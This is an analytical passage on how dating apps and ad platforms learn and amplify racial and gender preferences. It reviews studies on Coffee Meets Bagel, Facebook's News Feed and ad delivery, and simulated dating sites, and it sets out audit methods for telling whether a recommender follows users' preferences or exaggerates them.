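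The most recent evidence concerns stated preferences. For *State-level pathogen prevalence is associated with fewer interracial marriages*, Freeman, Kusano and Schug (2026) collected 16,732 heterosexual profiles from a popular dating site, covering the areas around the 50 US state capitals, but do not say when. The odds that a white user would accept only their own race were 2.9 times those of other users, after adjustment for sex, age, education and local conditions. Women's odds were 2.6 times men's. People in states that still banned interracial marriage in 1967, when the Supreme Court struck down such laws, had about 1.5 times the odds of people elsewhere. Preferences were also stricter in states with more infectious disease, but this correlation does not show that disease was the cause.

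Freeman and colleagues warn that stated preferences may mean different things in different places. A white user in an almost entirely white area has little reason to exclude other races, because few people of other races will appear. Freeman and colleagues cite Potârcă and Mills (2015), who linked racial preferences on dating profiles in European countries to the diversity of the population.

Together, these studies are strong evidence that race affected American users' choices, and fairly strong evidence that the effect included a hierarchy as well as a preference for one's own group. They are a poor guide to the size of either effect today, because the behavioural data from Hitsch and colleagues and from OkCupid are more than a decade old, and the 2026 study covers only what people wrote on their profiles.

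### How a system learns the pattern from likes alone

Nader points out in *Dating Through the Filters* (2021) that collaborative filtering can pick up these patterns without any record of users' race. In the 90/10 example with a same-group preference, a user chosen at random has a 10% chance of belonging to B. If that user likes a B profile, the chance rises to 0.1 × 0.5 / 0.23, or 22%. Somebody who has liked one B profile will therefore like another 26.5% of the time, compared with 23% for the average user, and will like an A profile 43.5% of the time instead of 47%. These differences are small, but a system with likes from many thousands of users can detect them. It will find two unlabeled clusters of profiles, corresponding to A and B, that appeal to somewhat different people.

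Once the system has found the clusters, it can place a new user quickly. Suppose a new user sees ten profiles from each cluster and likes five from B and two from A. Users in B are 64 times as likely as users in A to respond this way. Since A has nine times as many users, the odds are 64 to 9 that the new user belongs to B, a probability of 88%. If the user responds the same way to the next twenty profiles, the probability passes 99%. Real recommenders seldom make this calculation explicitly, but any method that groups people by their likes uses the same information.

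A racial hierarchy is even easier to learn, because the system doesn't have to sort the viewers. If everybody likes B profiles less often, their low like rate is enough to push them down the list. In Nader's example, if Asian women on Tinder tend to rate black men's profiles lower than other men's, the app can learn not to show a black man to women with similar histories of likes, even though it has no data on his race or theirs. About 80% of OkCupid's users were white, so Nader argues that what the system learns from all users' likes will lean towards white users' preferences.

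Nader's main concern is that collaborative filtering can make users' behaviour more alike and deepen existing racial biases. In the process, it can ignore the preferences of people whose tastes differ from those of their group. Suppose a B user likes both groups equally, and so likes four of the ten profiles from each cluster. In the calculation above, those likes are not evidence for either group, so the system keeps its starting assumption that the user has a 90% chance of belonging to A. It will then recommend mostly A profiles to a user who has shown no preference. With enough data, a more flexible model could learn that some users like both groups, so the problem is likely to be worst for new users and people with unusual tastes. Recommendations also affect which profiles users see and like next, so a system may exaggerate the pattern it learned.

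### Coffee Meets Bagel

Coffee Meets Bagel, a dating app, asked users whether they had a preference about ethnicity. Some who said they had none complained that the app still sent them only people of their own ethnicity. Nader quotes the company's explanation, which BuzzFeed News published in January 2016.

The company said its system treated "no preference" as meaning that the user did not care about ethnicity, even if every suggestion was of the same one. The system therefore suggested people who strongly preferred the user's own ethnicity. The company added that, according to its data, users who stated no preference still tended to prefer people of their own ethnicity, perhaps subconsciously.

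This explanation combines two mechanisms. One comes from other people's preferences and would affect even a user who really was indifferent to ethnicity. Suppose an Asian woman who has no ethnic preference, and states none, could meet 100 men, 20 of them Asian. Twelve of the Asian men and four of the others have asked for Asian women. If the app shows her these 16 men first, 75% of her first 16 suggestions will be Asian, although Asian men make up 20% of the pool.

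The other mechanism predicts the user's own choices. Its prediction matches what Hitsch and colleagues found for women who claimed to have no preference, but not what they found for men. Even for women, it holds only on average. A user may tick "no preference" because she is indifferent, because she wants to meet a variety of people, or because she is reluctant to admit a racial preference. An app that treats all three alike will serve some of them badly.

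Nader takes the case as evidence that a recommender can override what a user has explicitly asked for. Strictly speaking, a list of people of one ethnicity does not contradict "no preference", because someone who is indifferent has no reason to object to it. But users evidently expected something else, and the company had not made clear how the app would interpret that answer. The case is also unusual because the company explained the results. Without that explanation, a user could not have known whether the list reflected her own past likes, other people's requests or who lived nearby.

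### What the main apps disclose

Companies seldom publish how they rank people. When Nader wrote in 2021, Tinder put recommended profiles first and also offered ten "Top Picks" a day. Hinge paired users each day as "Most Compatible", based on their past activity and interests. Nader thought such apps probably used a form of collaborative filtering, but the formulas were not public.

OkCupid has been a little more open. Williams recalls Christian Rudder, the company's co-founder and former president, saying at a sociology conference in 2015 that its matching scores combined users' attractiveness ratings, how often they sent and answered messages, and how much traffic their profiles attracted. If other users' ratings follow a racial hierarchy, a score like this will reproduce that hierarchy in the recommendations, even if race is not an input.

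Outsiders who test an app have very little information to work with. Kalra, Varghese and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Gender Disparities in Bumble's Match Recommendations*, studied gender on Bumble in India. They asked five people to create two profiles each, identical except that one gave the person's gender as non-binary, and recorded the 2,589 profiles that Bumble showed them. Bumble showed men's profiles 9.1% more women than it showed the matching non-binary profiles. With so few participants, the difference might come from when or how each person used the app. The researchers also had to guess how the ranking worked. They believed Bumble used a desirability score, based partly on how many people liked a profile, because Tinder had used one. The same method could test for racial differences, but it would need many more accounts and some control over which profiles each account liked.

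Ethnicity filters are easier to check, because users can see them, but companies change them. Curington said in 2023 that some companies had removed their race filters. Freeman and colleagues chose their site because, when they collected their data, it displayed the races each user was willing to date. More is known about the Dutch app Breeze, because a human rights body examined its algorithm. These accounts do not show how Tinder, Hinge, Bumble or OkCupid rank people in 2026, or which still offer ethnicity filters.

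An auditor judging a particular app would need figures that only the company has, such as how often each group's profiles appear and how often each group of viewers likes them. The auditor should also ask what the app does when a user states no preference. Curington points out that because the algorithms are secret, their effect on users is hard to study. She thinks apps may show black women, black men and Asian men less often because past users liked them less, but she doesn't claim to have measured this.

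## Testing whether a recommender reflects preferences or exaggerates them

A company may defend its recommender's skewed lists by saying that it only gives users what they want. That is true only if users' behaviour shows what they want and the lists are no more skewed than that behaviour. An auditor can test both conditions, and a dating app may fail either one. An app that exactly copies users' careless swipes will misrepresent their preferences. Even when users swipe sincerely, the app can turn a mild preference into lists that contain only one race.

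### Stated, observed and considered preferences

A user's stated preference is what she tells the app or a researcher, her observed preference is what her likes imply, and her considered preference is what she would choose on reflection. Suppose a woman says that race doesn't matter to her. She swipes quickly through 100 men of her own race and 100 other men, and likes 50 of the first group and 30 of the second. If she had read every profile properly, she would have liked 50 and 45. Other men should make up 50% of her recommendations based on her stated preference, 37.5% based on her observed preference, and about 47% based on her considered preference. A list with 37.5% other men matches her swipes, but it is more skewed toward her own race than a list based on her stated or considered preference.

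Stated preferences are easy to collect, but people may hide a racial preference or not know they have one. In the dating study by Hitsch and colleagues, women who said ethnicity didn't matter behaved much like women who had asked for a partner of their own ethnicity. Preferences inferred from behaviour avoid this problem, but they depend on which actions the app tracks, how quickly people choose, and whom the app has shown them.

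*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) argues that many systems predict behaviour when their makers want to know a mental state, such as a preference. Its example is a "smart" pantry that restocks whatever its owner eats. The owner can't resist Doritos, so he used to buy only a few small bags. Because he always finishes them, the pantry orders bigger bags. It predicts his eating very well, and he ends up eating more Doritos than he wants to. More data would only improve the prediction of what he eats. To find out what he wants, the designer needs a theory of how the owner's behaviour differs from his preferences.

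Considered preference is the most attractive benchmark and the hardest to measure. In *Algorithms As a Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025) define it as what people would choose if they applied their most considered judgement to all the information available at the time. Kleinberg and his co-authors accept that nobody can measure a person's true preferences, and note that quick reactions sometimes serve people better than deliberation, particularly in situations where they have had practice. A dater's quick reaction to a photograph may be a mistake, or it may be attraction, which is part of what the dater is looking for. An auditor can only estimate considered preferences, by giving people more time and information or by asking them afterwards whether they were glad of their choices.

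### A model of fast choices

In *Automating Automaticity* (2023), Agan, Davenport and colleagues tested whether systems trained on quick choices learn more bias than users would endorse. They drew on psychological research suggesting that people favour their own group more when they act automatically than when they deliberate.

In their model, a user scrolls through posts by members of her own group and of an out-group. Each post has a utility u, which is how much she would value it on reflection. The chance that she clicks on an own-group post depends on u alone. For an out-group post, the model replaces u with u × (1 − b), where b is larger when she chooses quickly. If u is 1, she has a 73% chance of clicking on an own-group post. For an equally valuable out-group post, the chance is 71% if b is 0.1, as it might be for slow choices, and 65% if b is 0.4.

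A ranking based on clicks will therefore favour the user's own group more than a ranking based on utility, and the gap will be largest when users click in a hurry. The formula works as intended only when u is positive. If the user would click on a post less than half the time, u is negative, and the same discount would make an out-group post more likely to get a click. The broader argument doesn't depend on this formula, only on an extra penalty for out-group posts that grows as users click faster.

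The recommender adds further problems because it has to predict a new post's click rate from similar posts. If users avoid only some out-group posts, the system may give lower scores to all posts with the same recorded features. It also pools data across users, so one person's prejudice can affect what another person sees.

### The film experiments

Agan and colleagues first tested the model with 981 American adults, who chose four films from a list of 42. Each film came with a real review, but the researchers randomly assigned the reviewer a name that suggested a race and sex. Because the names were random, people who ignored the names would choose own-group and out-group recommendations equally often. The researchers promised participants a link to watch one of their choices, which gave them some reason to choose well.

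Roughly half of the participants had five minutes, with a clock counting down in milliseconds and a warning that this was not much time. The others had fifteen minutes and were told it was plenty. A second experiment used the same design with 753 white men. The researchers then trained one algorithm on the rushed choices and another on the unrushed ones, and had both rank films for the same group of participants whose choices they had not used in training.

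| | Own-group advantage in choices, unrushed | Own-group advantage in choices, rushed | Own-group advantage in ranking, unrushed | Own-group advantage in ranking, rushed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 1.4 points | 3.1 points | about 1 place | 2.7 places |
| Second experiment (white men) | 0.8 points | 0.5 points | 1.9 places | 3.3 places |

The first experiment supports the model. Rushing roughly doubled the preference for own-group recommendations, and the algorithm trained on rushed choices was more skewed. The second supports it less well, because rushing did not increase the men's preference for their own group and neither gap in their choices was statistically significant. Yet both rankings favoured own-group films, and the one trained on rushed choices favoured them more.

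Agan and colleagues explain this by noting that an algorithm averages over many choices, which removes much of the random variation and makes a small group difference easier to detect. But an algorithm will also rank by a difference that arose by chance in its training data. The second experiment therefore shows that a ranking can be skewed even when the choices behind it look fair, but it doesn't show that haste was the reason. In both experiments, a reviewer also counted as own-group if they shared the participant's race or sex, so the results can't separate bias based on race from bias based on sex.

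### The Facebook audits

Agan and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a real product by comparing two Facebook algorithms. News Feed ranks posts, including those by a user's friends, and People You May Know suggests new friends. In a survey of 300 people, users said they put more thought into adding a friend than into reacting to a post. If the model is right, News Feed should therefore have learned more bias.

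Between March and October 2020, 662 American users shared their screens with an interviewer and scrolled through their first 60 News Feed posts. When a post came from a person, the user rated it on a scale from 1 ("can skip") to 7 ("definitely want to see"), and the interviewer noted the person's apparent race. Of these users, 436 also went through 60 suggestions from People You May Know and rated how familiar each person was.

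News Feed put posts by people of the user's own race 1.19 places higher than posts by people of other races that the user wanted to see just as much. That is about the effect of a 0.7 standard deviation increase in how much the user wanted to see a post. Users gave nearly identical ratings to posts from both groups, so their stated preferences can't explain the gap. The researchers detected no bias in People You May Know. Their estimate slightly favoured people of other races, and they could rule out an advantage for people of the user's own race larger than about 0.19 places.

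The researchers repeated the audit with about 200 users in India, this time comparing Hindus and Muslims. News Feed ranked posts by people of the user's own religion 1.11 places higher. In People You May Know, the gap was about a fifth of a place and not statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out an advantage of up to 0.84 places. The Indian audit is therefore weaker evidence that People You May Know was fair.

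Agan and colleagues think it is unlikely that the American users hid a racial preference when they rated posts, because nobody told the users that the study was about race, and none of the 50 people asked to guess its purpose mentioned race. A user who wanted to appear unbiased would also have had to keep track of ratings for dozens of posts. The gap remained among posts by people outside the family, so Facebook favouring relatives, who are usually of the same race, does not fully explain it.

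The comparison between the two algorithms is harder to interpret. They differ in many ways besides how quickly users choose, and the researchers could not see how either one works. The researchers also judged News Feed by whether users said they wanted to see a post, but People You May Know by how familiar users were with the person suggested. A user may recognise somebody without wanting to add them as a friend. And because the researchers studied only the first 60 entries, they could not detect people whom an algorithm had left out altogether. If People You May Know rarely suggested people of other races but ranked those few fairly, the researchers would find no bias.

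The audits are good evidence that News Feed's rankings in 2020 differed from what users said they wanted, but only suggestive evidence that fast choices caused the difference. The American sample was young, about two-thirds female and about 40% Asian, although reweighting it to resemble the national population gave similar results. The study does not appear to have a journal version. EconPapers' *Details about Diag Davenport*, updated in June 2026, lists it only as a working paper.

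### Daters who said race did not matter

In *Not Just a Preference*, Ma and Gajos (2022) compared what people said they wanted with what they chose on a simulated dating site. Their 1,907 participants were unpaid volunteers, and more than half had never used a dating site. Each participant first answered questions about an ideal partner, such as whether that person should enjoy camping, and marked some questions as unimportant. They then liked or rejected 15 invented profiles, five each of Asian, black and white people.

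The profiles used computer-generated faces that other people had rated as similarly attractive. Each race had five profiles, which matched the participant's important answers at the same five levels, from 20% to 100%. The researchers could therefore pair a white profile with a black one that fitted the participant's stated wishes equally well. They scored a pair as 1 if the participant liked only the white person, −1 if the participant liked only the black person, and 0 if the participant treated them alike.

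After choosing, 1,338 participants said that race had not been an important factor. The roughly 490 of them who used an ordinary swiping design had an average score of 0.043, meaning they liked only the white person about 4 percentage points more often than they liked only the black person. The paper also reports that they chose only the white profile in 25% of pairs and only the black one in 15%, which would imply a gap of 10 points. The smaller figure is more plausible because it fits the overall rates at which these participants liked white and black profiles, 62% and 58%. Participants who said race was important had an average score of 0.23.

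Among people who said race didn't matter, the men's average bias was 0.09 and the women's was zero. Some participants may have misreported their motives, but others may not have known that race had affected them. A different layout reduced the bias, which suggests that part of it depended on how the site presented people. The researchers left participants' own race out of the analysis, partly because 24% had not given it, so we can't tell from the result whether white participants favoured their own group or participants of all races favoured white people.

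Even with the smaller gap, an app that learned from these likes would put white profiles ahead of equally suitable black ones for people who said they had no racial preference. Ma and Gajos suggest that this may explain why Coffee Meets Bagel sent some users only profiles of people of their own ethnicity, but they did not train a recommender to test this.

### How ranking enlarges a small gap

Suppose a system predicts that a user will click on 20% of own-group profiles and 19% of out-group profiles, and has no other information to tell the profiles apart. If it sorts them by predicted click rate, this one-point gap is enough to put every own-group profile ahead of every out-group profile.

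If the list has five profiles from each group and attention to the profile in position k is proportional to 1/k, the top five, all from the user's own group, get 78% of the attention. That is 3.5 times as much as the out-group gets, although the predictions differ by only 5%. The out-group would get 49% of the clicks in a random order, but it gets 21% in the sorted list. If the system learns from those clicks without correcting for position, it will greatly overestimate the user's preference.

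Every own-group profile ranks first only because nothing else separates the profiles. Suppose people's real chances of a click vary around their group's average, with a standard deviation of 5 points. An own-group profile chosen at random would then have a higher chance of a click than a random out-group one 56% of the time. If the system's features explain only a little of this variation, its predictions might have a standard deviation of 1 point within each group. It would then put the own-group profile first 76% of the time, because a system relies more on group averages when it has less information about individuals.

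Agan and colleagues simulated the same one-point gap. With 500 posts, testing the clicks for a group difference gave an average p-value of 0.12, too high to count as significant. Testing the algorithm's predictions for the same posts gave 0.015. An auditor should therefore test the ranking, even if a test of the clicks finds nothing. The lower p-value doesn't prove that users are biased, since a model can also learn a chance difference and apply it consistently. But the people it ranks lower lose attention whether or not the difference was real.

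A third film experiment measured the effect on users' choices. All 757 participants were white men choosing in a hurry. Some saw the films in random order, and others saw them as ranked by the algorithm trained on rushed choices from the second experiment. The algorithm ranked own-group recommendations 8.3 places higher on average, about the same boost it gave to films in the participant's favourite genre. With random ordering, participants chose own-group recommendations 0.9 points more often, which could be due to chance. With the algorithm's ordering, the gap was 3.6 points, or about 4.3 in the paper's regression.

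Agan and colleagues call this a double penalty, because users favour their own group among the items they see and the algorithm makes them less likely to see items from other groups. They also looked for it on Facebook, where own-group posts were 44.7% of the posts that users most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten posts in News Feed, and 59.9% of the posts users had recently reacted to or commented on. The last figure is weak evidence of a second penalty, because it came from only 102 users and own-group posts were 60.1% of all the posts by people that the researchers recorded. The film experiment is better evidence, because the researchers controlled the order of the films.

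### Popularity bias and repeated learning

Popularity bias occurs when a recommender shows popular items even more often than their popularity warrants. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025), in *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case*, think Breeze's algorithm probably has this bias, because the company described favouring people with a high match percentage and did not mention any correction. They had no data to check this. Popularity bias can make an app less useful, since a dater may want somebody who suits them rather than somebody everyone likes.

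The bias can grow without any change in users' tastes. In the earlier 90/10 example, where A and B each prefer their own members, a B profile gets a like from 23% of random viewers and an A profile from 47%. Group B is 10% of users, so its share of all likes under random display is:

0.1 × 0.23 / (0.1 × 0.23 + 0.9 × 0.47) = 5.2%

Suppose the app starts with random display, then each week divides exposure between the groups according to their share of the previous week's likes.

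| Week | B's share of exposure | B's share of likes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5.2% |
| 2 | 5.2% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 1.3% | 0.6% |

The app counts the same preference again each week, so B's share roughly halves every time. This feedback loop resembles the one in predictive policing, with likes in place of recorded crimes. If the app divided each profile's likes by the number of times it had shown that profile, B's measured like rate would stay at 23% and its exposure would settle at 5.2%.

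A similar loop can make users more alike. Ma and Gajos cite *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, a 2018 paper by Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt. In its simulations, users' behaviour became more uniform when recommenders were trained on choices that earlier recommendations had influenced. Confounding here means that the data mix what users like with what the system showed them. The simulations show how this can happen, but not how strongly it affects any particular dating app.

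If an app stops showing B profiles to A users, its records will soon contain no recent likes from A users for B profiles. An auditor who compares the app's recommendation lists with those records will find a perfect match. To detect the exaggeration, the auditor needs likes that the app's ranking did not influence.

### What an exposure count can and cannot settle

In the 90/10 example, B's share of exposure has a simple interpretation at first. Parity is 10%, which is B's share of users. A share of 5.2% matches the preferences users would show under random display. Anything lower is amplification, because the disparity is larger than those preferences alone would produce. The table shows the results of five ways of filling the lists when every user gets the same small number of suggestions.

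| How the app fills its lists | B profiles in A users' lists | B profiles in B users' lists | B's share of all exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| In proportion to likes from all users | 5.2% | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| In proportion to likes from the viewer's own group | 4.3% | 22% | 6.0% |
| Most popular profiles first | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Profiles the viewer is most likely to like first | 0% | 100% | 10% |

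As before, ranking by popularity removes B profiles entirely, which is amplification. A perfect personal ranking gives B exactly 10% of exposure but separates the groups. An auditor who looked only at the final column would find no fault with the personal ranking.

The middle columns show that the personal ranking turns a preference for one's own group into complete separation. Under random display, 4.3% of A users' likes would go to B profiles, and 78% of B users' likes would go to A profiles, simply because there are so many of them. The personal ranking shows neither group any profiles from the other. The effects on total exposure happen to cancel out.

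The audit's result also depends on the baseline chosen for "following preference." The second and third methods both follow users' likes, but they give B 5.2% and 6.0% of exposure. The figures differ because B users like fewer profiles overall, so they account for a smaller share of all likes than of all lists. A company could also argue that a two-sided recommender should follow matches rather than likes. With random pairing, B users would have 2.9% of the places in matches, so an app that gave them 2.9% of exposure would look neutral if judged by matches but biased if judged by likes. An auditor should choose the baseline before seeing the results and explain the choice.

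### Parity, conditional parity and popularity

de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius compare several standards for deciding how much exposure a group should get. Demographic parity requires the average member of each group to appear equally often. It is easy to understand and seems to suit dating, where people of every race have an equal claim to be seen. Exposure may matter even more on Breeze than on other apps, because Breeze shows only a handful of profiles a day, and users can't keep swiping until they find people they prefer.

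One objection is that enforcing parity may make the app work less well for the average user. People might wait longer for a match, and some might leave. de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius see no general formula for weighing this drawback against the interests of the disadvantaged group. They think a tiny reduction in discrimination would not justify making the app much worse for everyone, but removing discrimination entirely would justify making it slightly worse. Most real choices fall between these extremes.

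Another objection is that groups may get different exposure for harmless reasons. Suppose members of one minority usually find a partner after a single date and leave the app, while members of another like to meet several people first. The first group gets less exposure because the app stops showing people who have left, but it is unclear that this harms anyone. To achieve parity, the app would have to keep showing people who no longer want dates or hide some people who still want them.

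Conditional parity deals with this by comparing people who are equal in some relevant way, such as how active they are. But the auditor has to choose the attribute, and one that seems neutral may itself result from the disadvantage. Suppose an app shows members of B half as often as members of A, and B users become discouraged and open the app on 10 days a month instead of 20. If the auditor divides exposure by active days, the two groups look equal, even though low exposure is what made B users less active. The auditor can check for this by measuring activity when people first join, before the app has affected their success. Comparing people on several attributes at once also brings back the problem of small groups, since an app may have too few users of each ethnicity who match on both income and height.

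A third approach, which computer scientists sometimes call equity, gives each group exposure in proportion to its merit, often measured by popularity. In the 90/10 example, this would give B 5.2% of exposure. Few people would object if a bookshop promoted popular books more than unpopular ones, but de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius think the approach suits dating less well, because it implies that some ethnic groups have more merit than others. This is a strong objection to using popularity as the goal, but proportional exposure is still useful as a measurement, because it marks the point where an app stops following users' likes and starts exaggerating them.

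An app can't satisfy both parity and proportional exposure when one group is more popular than another. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius also discuss causal fairness, in which experts map the ways ethnicity affects exposure and decide which are acceptable. The experts might accept that a person appears less often because they are inactive, but not because other users are racist. This method makes disagreements explicit, but experts can map the same app differently and reach different conclusions.

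### A test for amplification

A company can best find out what users would choose without the app's influence by showing a small share of profiles at random. It can put a random profile in a fixed position in some lists, record whether the user likes it, and calculate the like rate for each pairing of the viewer's and the profile's racial groups. It should draw these profiles from everyone who meets the user's basic requirements, such as age and distance. Otherwise the comparison would mix racial preference with where people live.

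The auditor then compares those likes with the app's ordinary lists. In the 90/10 example, 4.3% of the likes that A users give to random profiles go to B. If B profiles make up 4% of A users' ordinary exposure, with higher positions weighted more heavily, the app is roughly following their preference. If B profiles make up only 1%, the app is exaggerating that preference. The auditor should make the same comparison for B users, since opposite effects in the two groups can cancel out in the total.

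This takes a moderate amount of data. If the app showed 10,000 random profiles to A users, about 1,000 would belong to B and would get about 200 likes. The estimate of 4.3% would then have a margin of error of about 0.6 points, or somewhat more if a few users supplied most of the likes. B users are rarer, so the company would need to oversample them when choosing viewers. It would also need to know users' ethnicity, and those who volunteer it might not be typical of everyone on the app.

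This procedure tests the lists against observed preference. To test whether the swipes themselves exaggerate what people want, the company could ask some users to judge random profiles with more time and information, and see whether the racial gap shrinks. Agan and colleagues suggest an easier method for platforms that already record several kinds of behaviour. If a group does worse on quick actions than on slower ones, the difference gives a rough estimate of the bias that haste adds. A dating app could compare swipes with decisions to go on a date. This comparison is imperfect because users only make dating decisions about people who passed the swiping stage, so it leaves out anyone they rejected in a hurry.

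The company should repeat both tests over time. If the like rates for random profiles stay the same while B's exposure falls, the app is probably counting the same preference repeatedly. If the like rates for random profiles also move apart, users' preferences may be changing, and the app's earlier lists may be part of the reason. To check whether they are, the company can keep a random set of users on less skewed lists and compare their later choices with everyone else's.

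## Why preference-matching bias is hard to classify

An auditor can measure a gap between groups, trace its cause and check whether the system exaggerates it, and still not know whether the gap is unfair. For most systems, a few further questions settle this because their answers agree, but for a dating app the answers conflict.

### Six questions

An auditor can start by asking whether the prediction is accurate. The hospital tool that Obermeyer and colleagues studied predicted cost instead of illness, and people could see that it needed a better target without resolving a dispute about justice.

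If the prediction is accurate, the auditor should find out whose preference produces the gap and who bears the loss. Any loss from a film viewer's taste falls on the viewer herself, but when an employer ranks an applicant low because of his race, the applicant loses out because of someone else's preference.

The stakes also matter, because people have a right to fair consideration for a job, a home or medical treatment, but nobody has a right to a date with a particular person.

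An auditor should check whether users favor their own group, in which case everyone may do equally well, or mostly rank the groups the same way, in which case one group does badly almost everywhere. The system may also widen the gap between groups, and users' preferences cannot justify the part it adds.

| | Health score | Hiring ranking | Job advertisements | Driver ratings | Dating suggestions |
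|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the prediction accurate? | For cost, not for illness | Perhaps for past decisions, not for ability | Perhaps for clicks, not for qualifications | Perhaps for future ratings, not for driving | Often for likes, less surely for considered preferences |
| Whose preference drives the gap? | Nobody's | The employer's | Viewers' or other advertisers' | Passengers' | The user's own and other users' |
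| Who bears the loss? | Sick patients | Rejected applicants | People who never hear of the job | Drivers | Mainly people the app seldom shows |
| Is there a claim of right? | Yes | Yes | Yes, to equal access | Yes | Not to a partner; disputed for exposure |
| Same-group preference or hierarchy? | Neither | Usually hierarchy | Often stereotypes about jobs | Hierarchy, if most groups mark down the same drivers | A mixture |
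| Does the system add to the gap? | Yes, through its target | It can, by sorting | Yes, in experiments | It can, through a cutoff | It depends on the app |

A hiring ranking that reflects prejudice is easy to classify, because the applicant loses something he has a claim to and the preference responsible is someone else's. Job advertisements are harder to classify, because a platform can argue that it shows people what interests them.

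### Who sees a job advertisement

On Facebook, an advertiser chooses an audience, and whenever someone in that audience could see an ad, the platform holds an auction among the advertisers who want to reach that person. The highest bid doesn't always win. According to *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025), Meta multiplies each bid by the estimated chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click, and then adds a score for the ad's quality.

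An ad auction can turn a small difference in predicted clicks into a large difference in who sees an ad. Suppose an employer bids $2 per click on a job ad, and the platform estimates that men will click 3% of the time and women 2%. Leaving ad quality aside, showing the ad is worth 6 cents for a man and 4 cents for a woman. If the best competing ad is worth 5 cents for both, the platform shows the job ad only to men.

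In *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues tested whether Facebook skewed an ad's audience when the advertiser had not asked for it. They targeted ads for eleven kinds of job at the same audience, at the same time and with the same bidding strategy, so the ads faced the same competition. Their ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white. The audience for their supermarket cashier ads was 85% women, and the audience for their taxi ads was 75% black. In a similar test of housing ads, the white share of the audience ranged from 27% for luxury rentals to 49% for a cheap house. Facebook does not report race, so the researchers estimated it from voter records and viewers' locations. They warn that their results may not hold for all lumber or housing ads.

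Ali and colleagues accept that viewers' different interests may be a reasonable defence of Facebook's skewed delivery of music ads. An ad for country albums reached an audience that was 80% white, and one for hip-hop albums reached an audience that was 13% white. But they also found that the skew did not depend on how viewers reacted to an ad. They made pictures of stereotypically male or female interest 98% transparent, so people saw a blank square while software could still detect the image. When they targeted all US users, the audience was about 60% male for the hidden "male" pictures and about 45% male for the hidden "female" ones. Since viewers could not see the difference, the skew almost certainly came from Facebook's automatic guess about who would be interested. That guess may have come from other people's past behaviour, but it was not a choice these viewers had made.

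Other advertisers' preferences can also produce a gender gap in who sees an ad. When Ali and colleagues ran identical ads with different budgets, the audience was over 55% male at the lowest budgets and under 45% male at high ones. A likely reason is that other advertisers bid more for women, so a small budget mostly reaches men. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) describes a field test in which Lambrecht and Tucker found the same mechanism in ads for science and engineering jobs. Women then miss a job ad because shops want them as customers, whether or not they would have liked the job.

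Differences in qualifications could be a better excuse for skewed delivery of job ads. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) tested this in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* by pairing ads for similar jobs at companies that employed different proportions of men and women. For example, Domino's and Instacart both advertised for delivery drivers, but 98% of Domino's drivers were men and more than half of Instacart's were women. Facebook showed the Domino's ad to relatively more men. It produced the same kind of skew in ads for software engineers at Nvidia and Netflix, and for sales staff at a car dealer and a jeweller. On LinkedIn, eight of nine trials showed no significant skew, but the researchers inferred viewers' sex from their locations, which LinkedIn withheld for about 30–45% of views.

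The researchers had asked Facebook to find people likely to respond. When they instead asked it to reach as many people as possible, the gaps shrank but remained significant in seven of nine trials. An employer who wants applicants may therefore increase the skew unintentionally, but Facebook's system produces some of it under either instruction. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has since found that Meta, Facebook's owner, discriminates by sex in showing job ads, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (2026).

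The amount of skew Meta allows also depends on what an ad offers. Under a 2022 settlement with the US government, Meta built a system that adjusts bids when the racial or sex makeup of a housing ad's audience differs too much from that of the users who could have seen it. Meta later voluntarily applied the system to job and credit ads. Imana and colleagues ran 36 pairs of identical ads for products such as hair care, golf and insurance, and declared one ad in each pair as housing. In all 18 tests of race, more than 10% of the uncorrected ad's views would have had to go to a different group to match the expected audience. The system brought every ad declared as housing below that limit.

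The correction was much weaker when the researchers declared the hair ad as a job or credit ad. Its audience was then 55–60% black, compared with 60–65% without correction and about 44% when they declared it as a housing ad. Across all the tests, the housing correction reduced the number of people reached by about 10% and raised the cost per person by 12%. In four of six tests of the hair ad, the correction reduced reach in both of the groups compared. The Justice Department said court oversight of the settlement would run through June 27, 2026.

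Some ads matter to people who miss them even when they aren't for jobs or housing. Corpus and Koenecke found that a state agency's Google ads for small-business grants and advice went disproportionately to men, though the agency wanted to reach both sexes equally. In *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media*, Bär, Corso and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 110,000 ads from the 2024 European Parliament elections. The male share of the audience was 6 percentage points higher for populist parties' ads than for other ads, after adjustment for content, targeting and competition. Men may well be more interested in these parties, but a woman who never sees a party's ads has less chance to consider or reject its message, and she can't tell that she is missing the ads.

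### Passengers and hosts

Driver ratings make the source of the preference clearer. Suppose a taxi platform removes drivers whose average rating falls below 4.6 stars, and unprejudiced passengers would give one driver an average of 4.65. If one passenger in ten takes off a star because of his race, his average falls to 4.55 and the platform removes him, even though nine in ten passengers rated him fairly and no passenger decided to dismiss him.

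Rosenblat, Levy, Barocas and Hwang (2017), in *Discriminating Tastes*, argued that passengers' prejudice could lower drivers' ratings and lead Uber to dismiss them. They relied on research about bias in other kinds of evaluation rather than Uber's figures by race, so they did not measure the risk. If the risk is real, the platform can predict future ratings accurately and still treat drivers unfairly, because the ratings reflect passengers' attitudes as well as the quality of the ride.

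Airbnb is closer to dating, since a host decides whether to let a stranger into a home. For *Racial Discrimination in the Sharing Economy*, Edelman, Luca and Svirsky (2017) sent hosts requests that differed only in the guest's name. Hosts accepted guests with distinctively black names about 16% less often than those with distinctively white names. This was true of both hosts who shared their home and hosts with several properties, so a wish for privacy at home can't explain all of it. A host who lives with guests has a stronger claim to choose them than an absent landlord does, but the host's preference harms the guest in both cases.

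### Fairness definitions that allow for preferences

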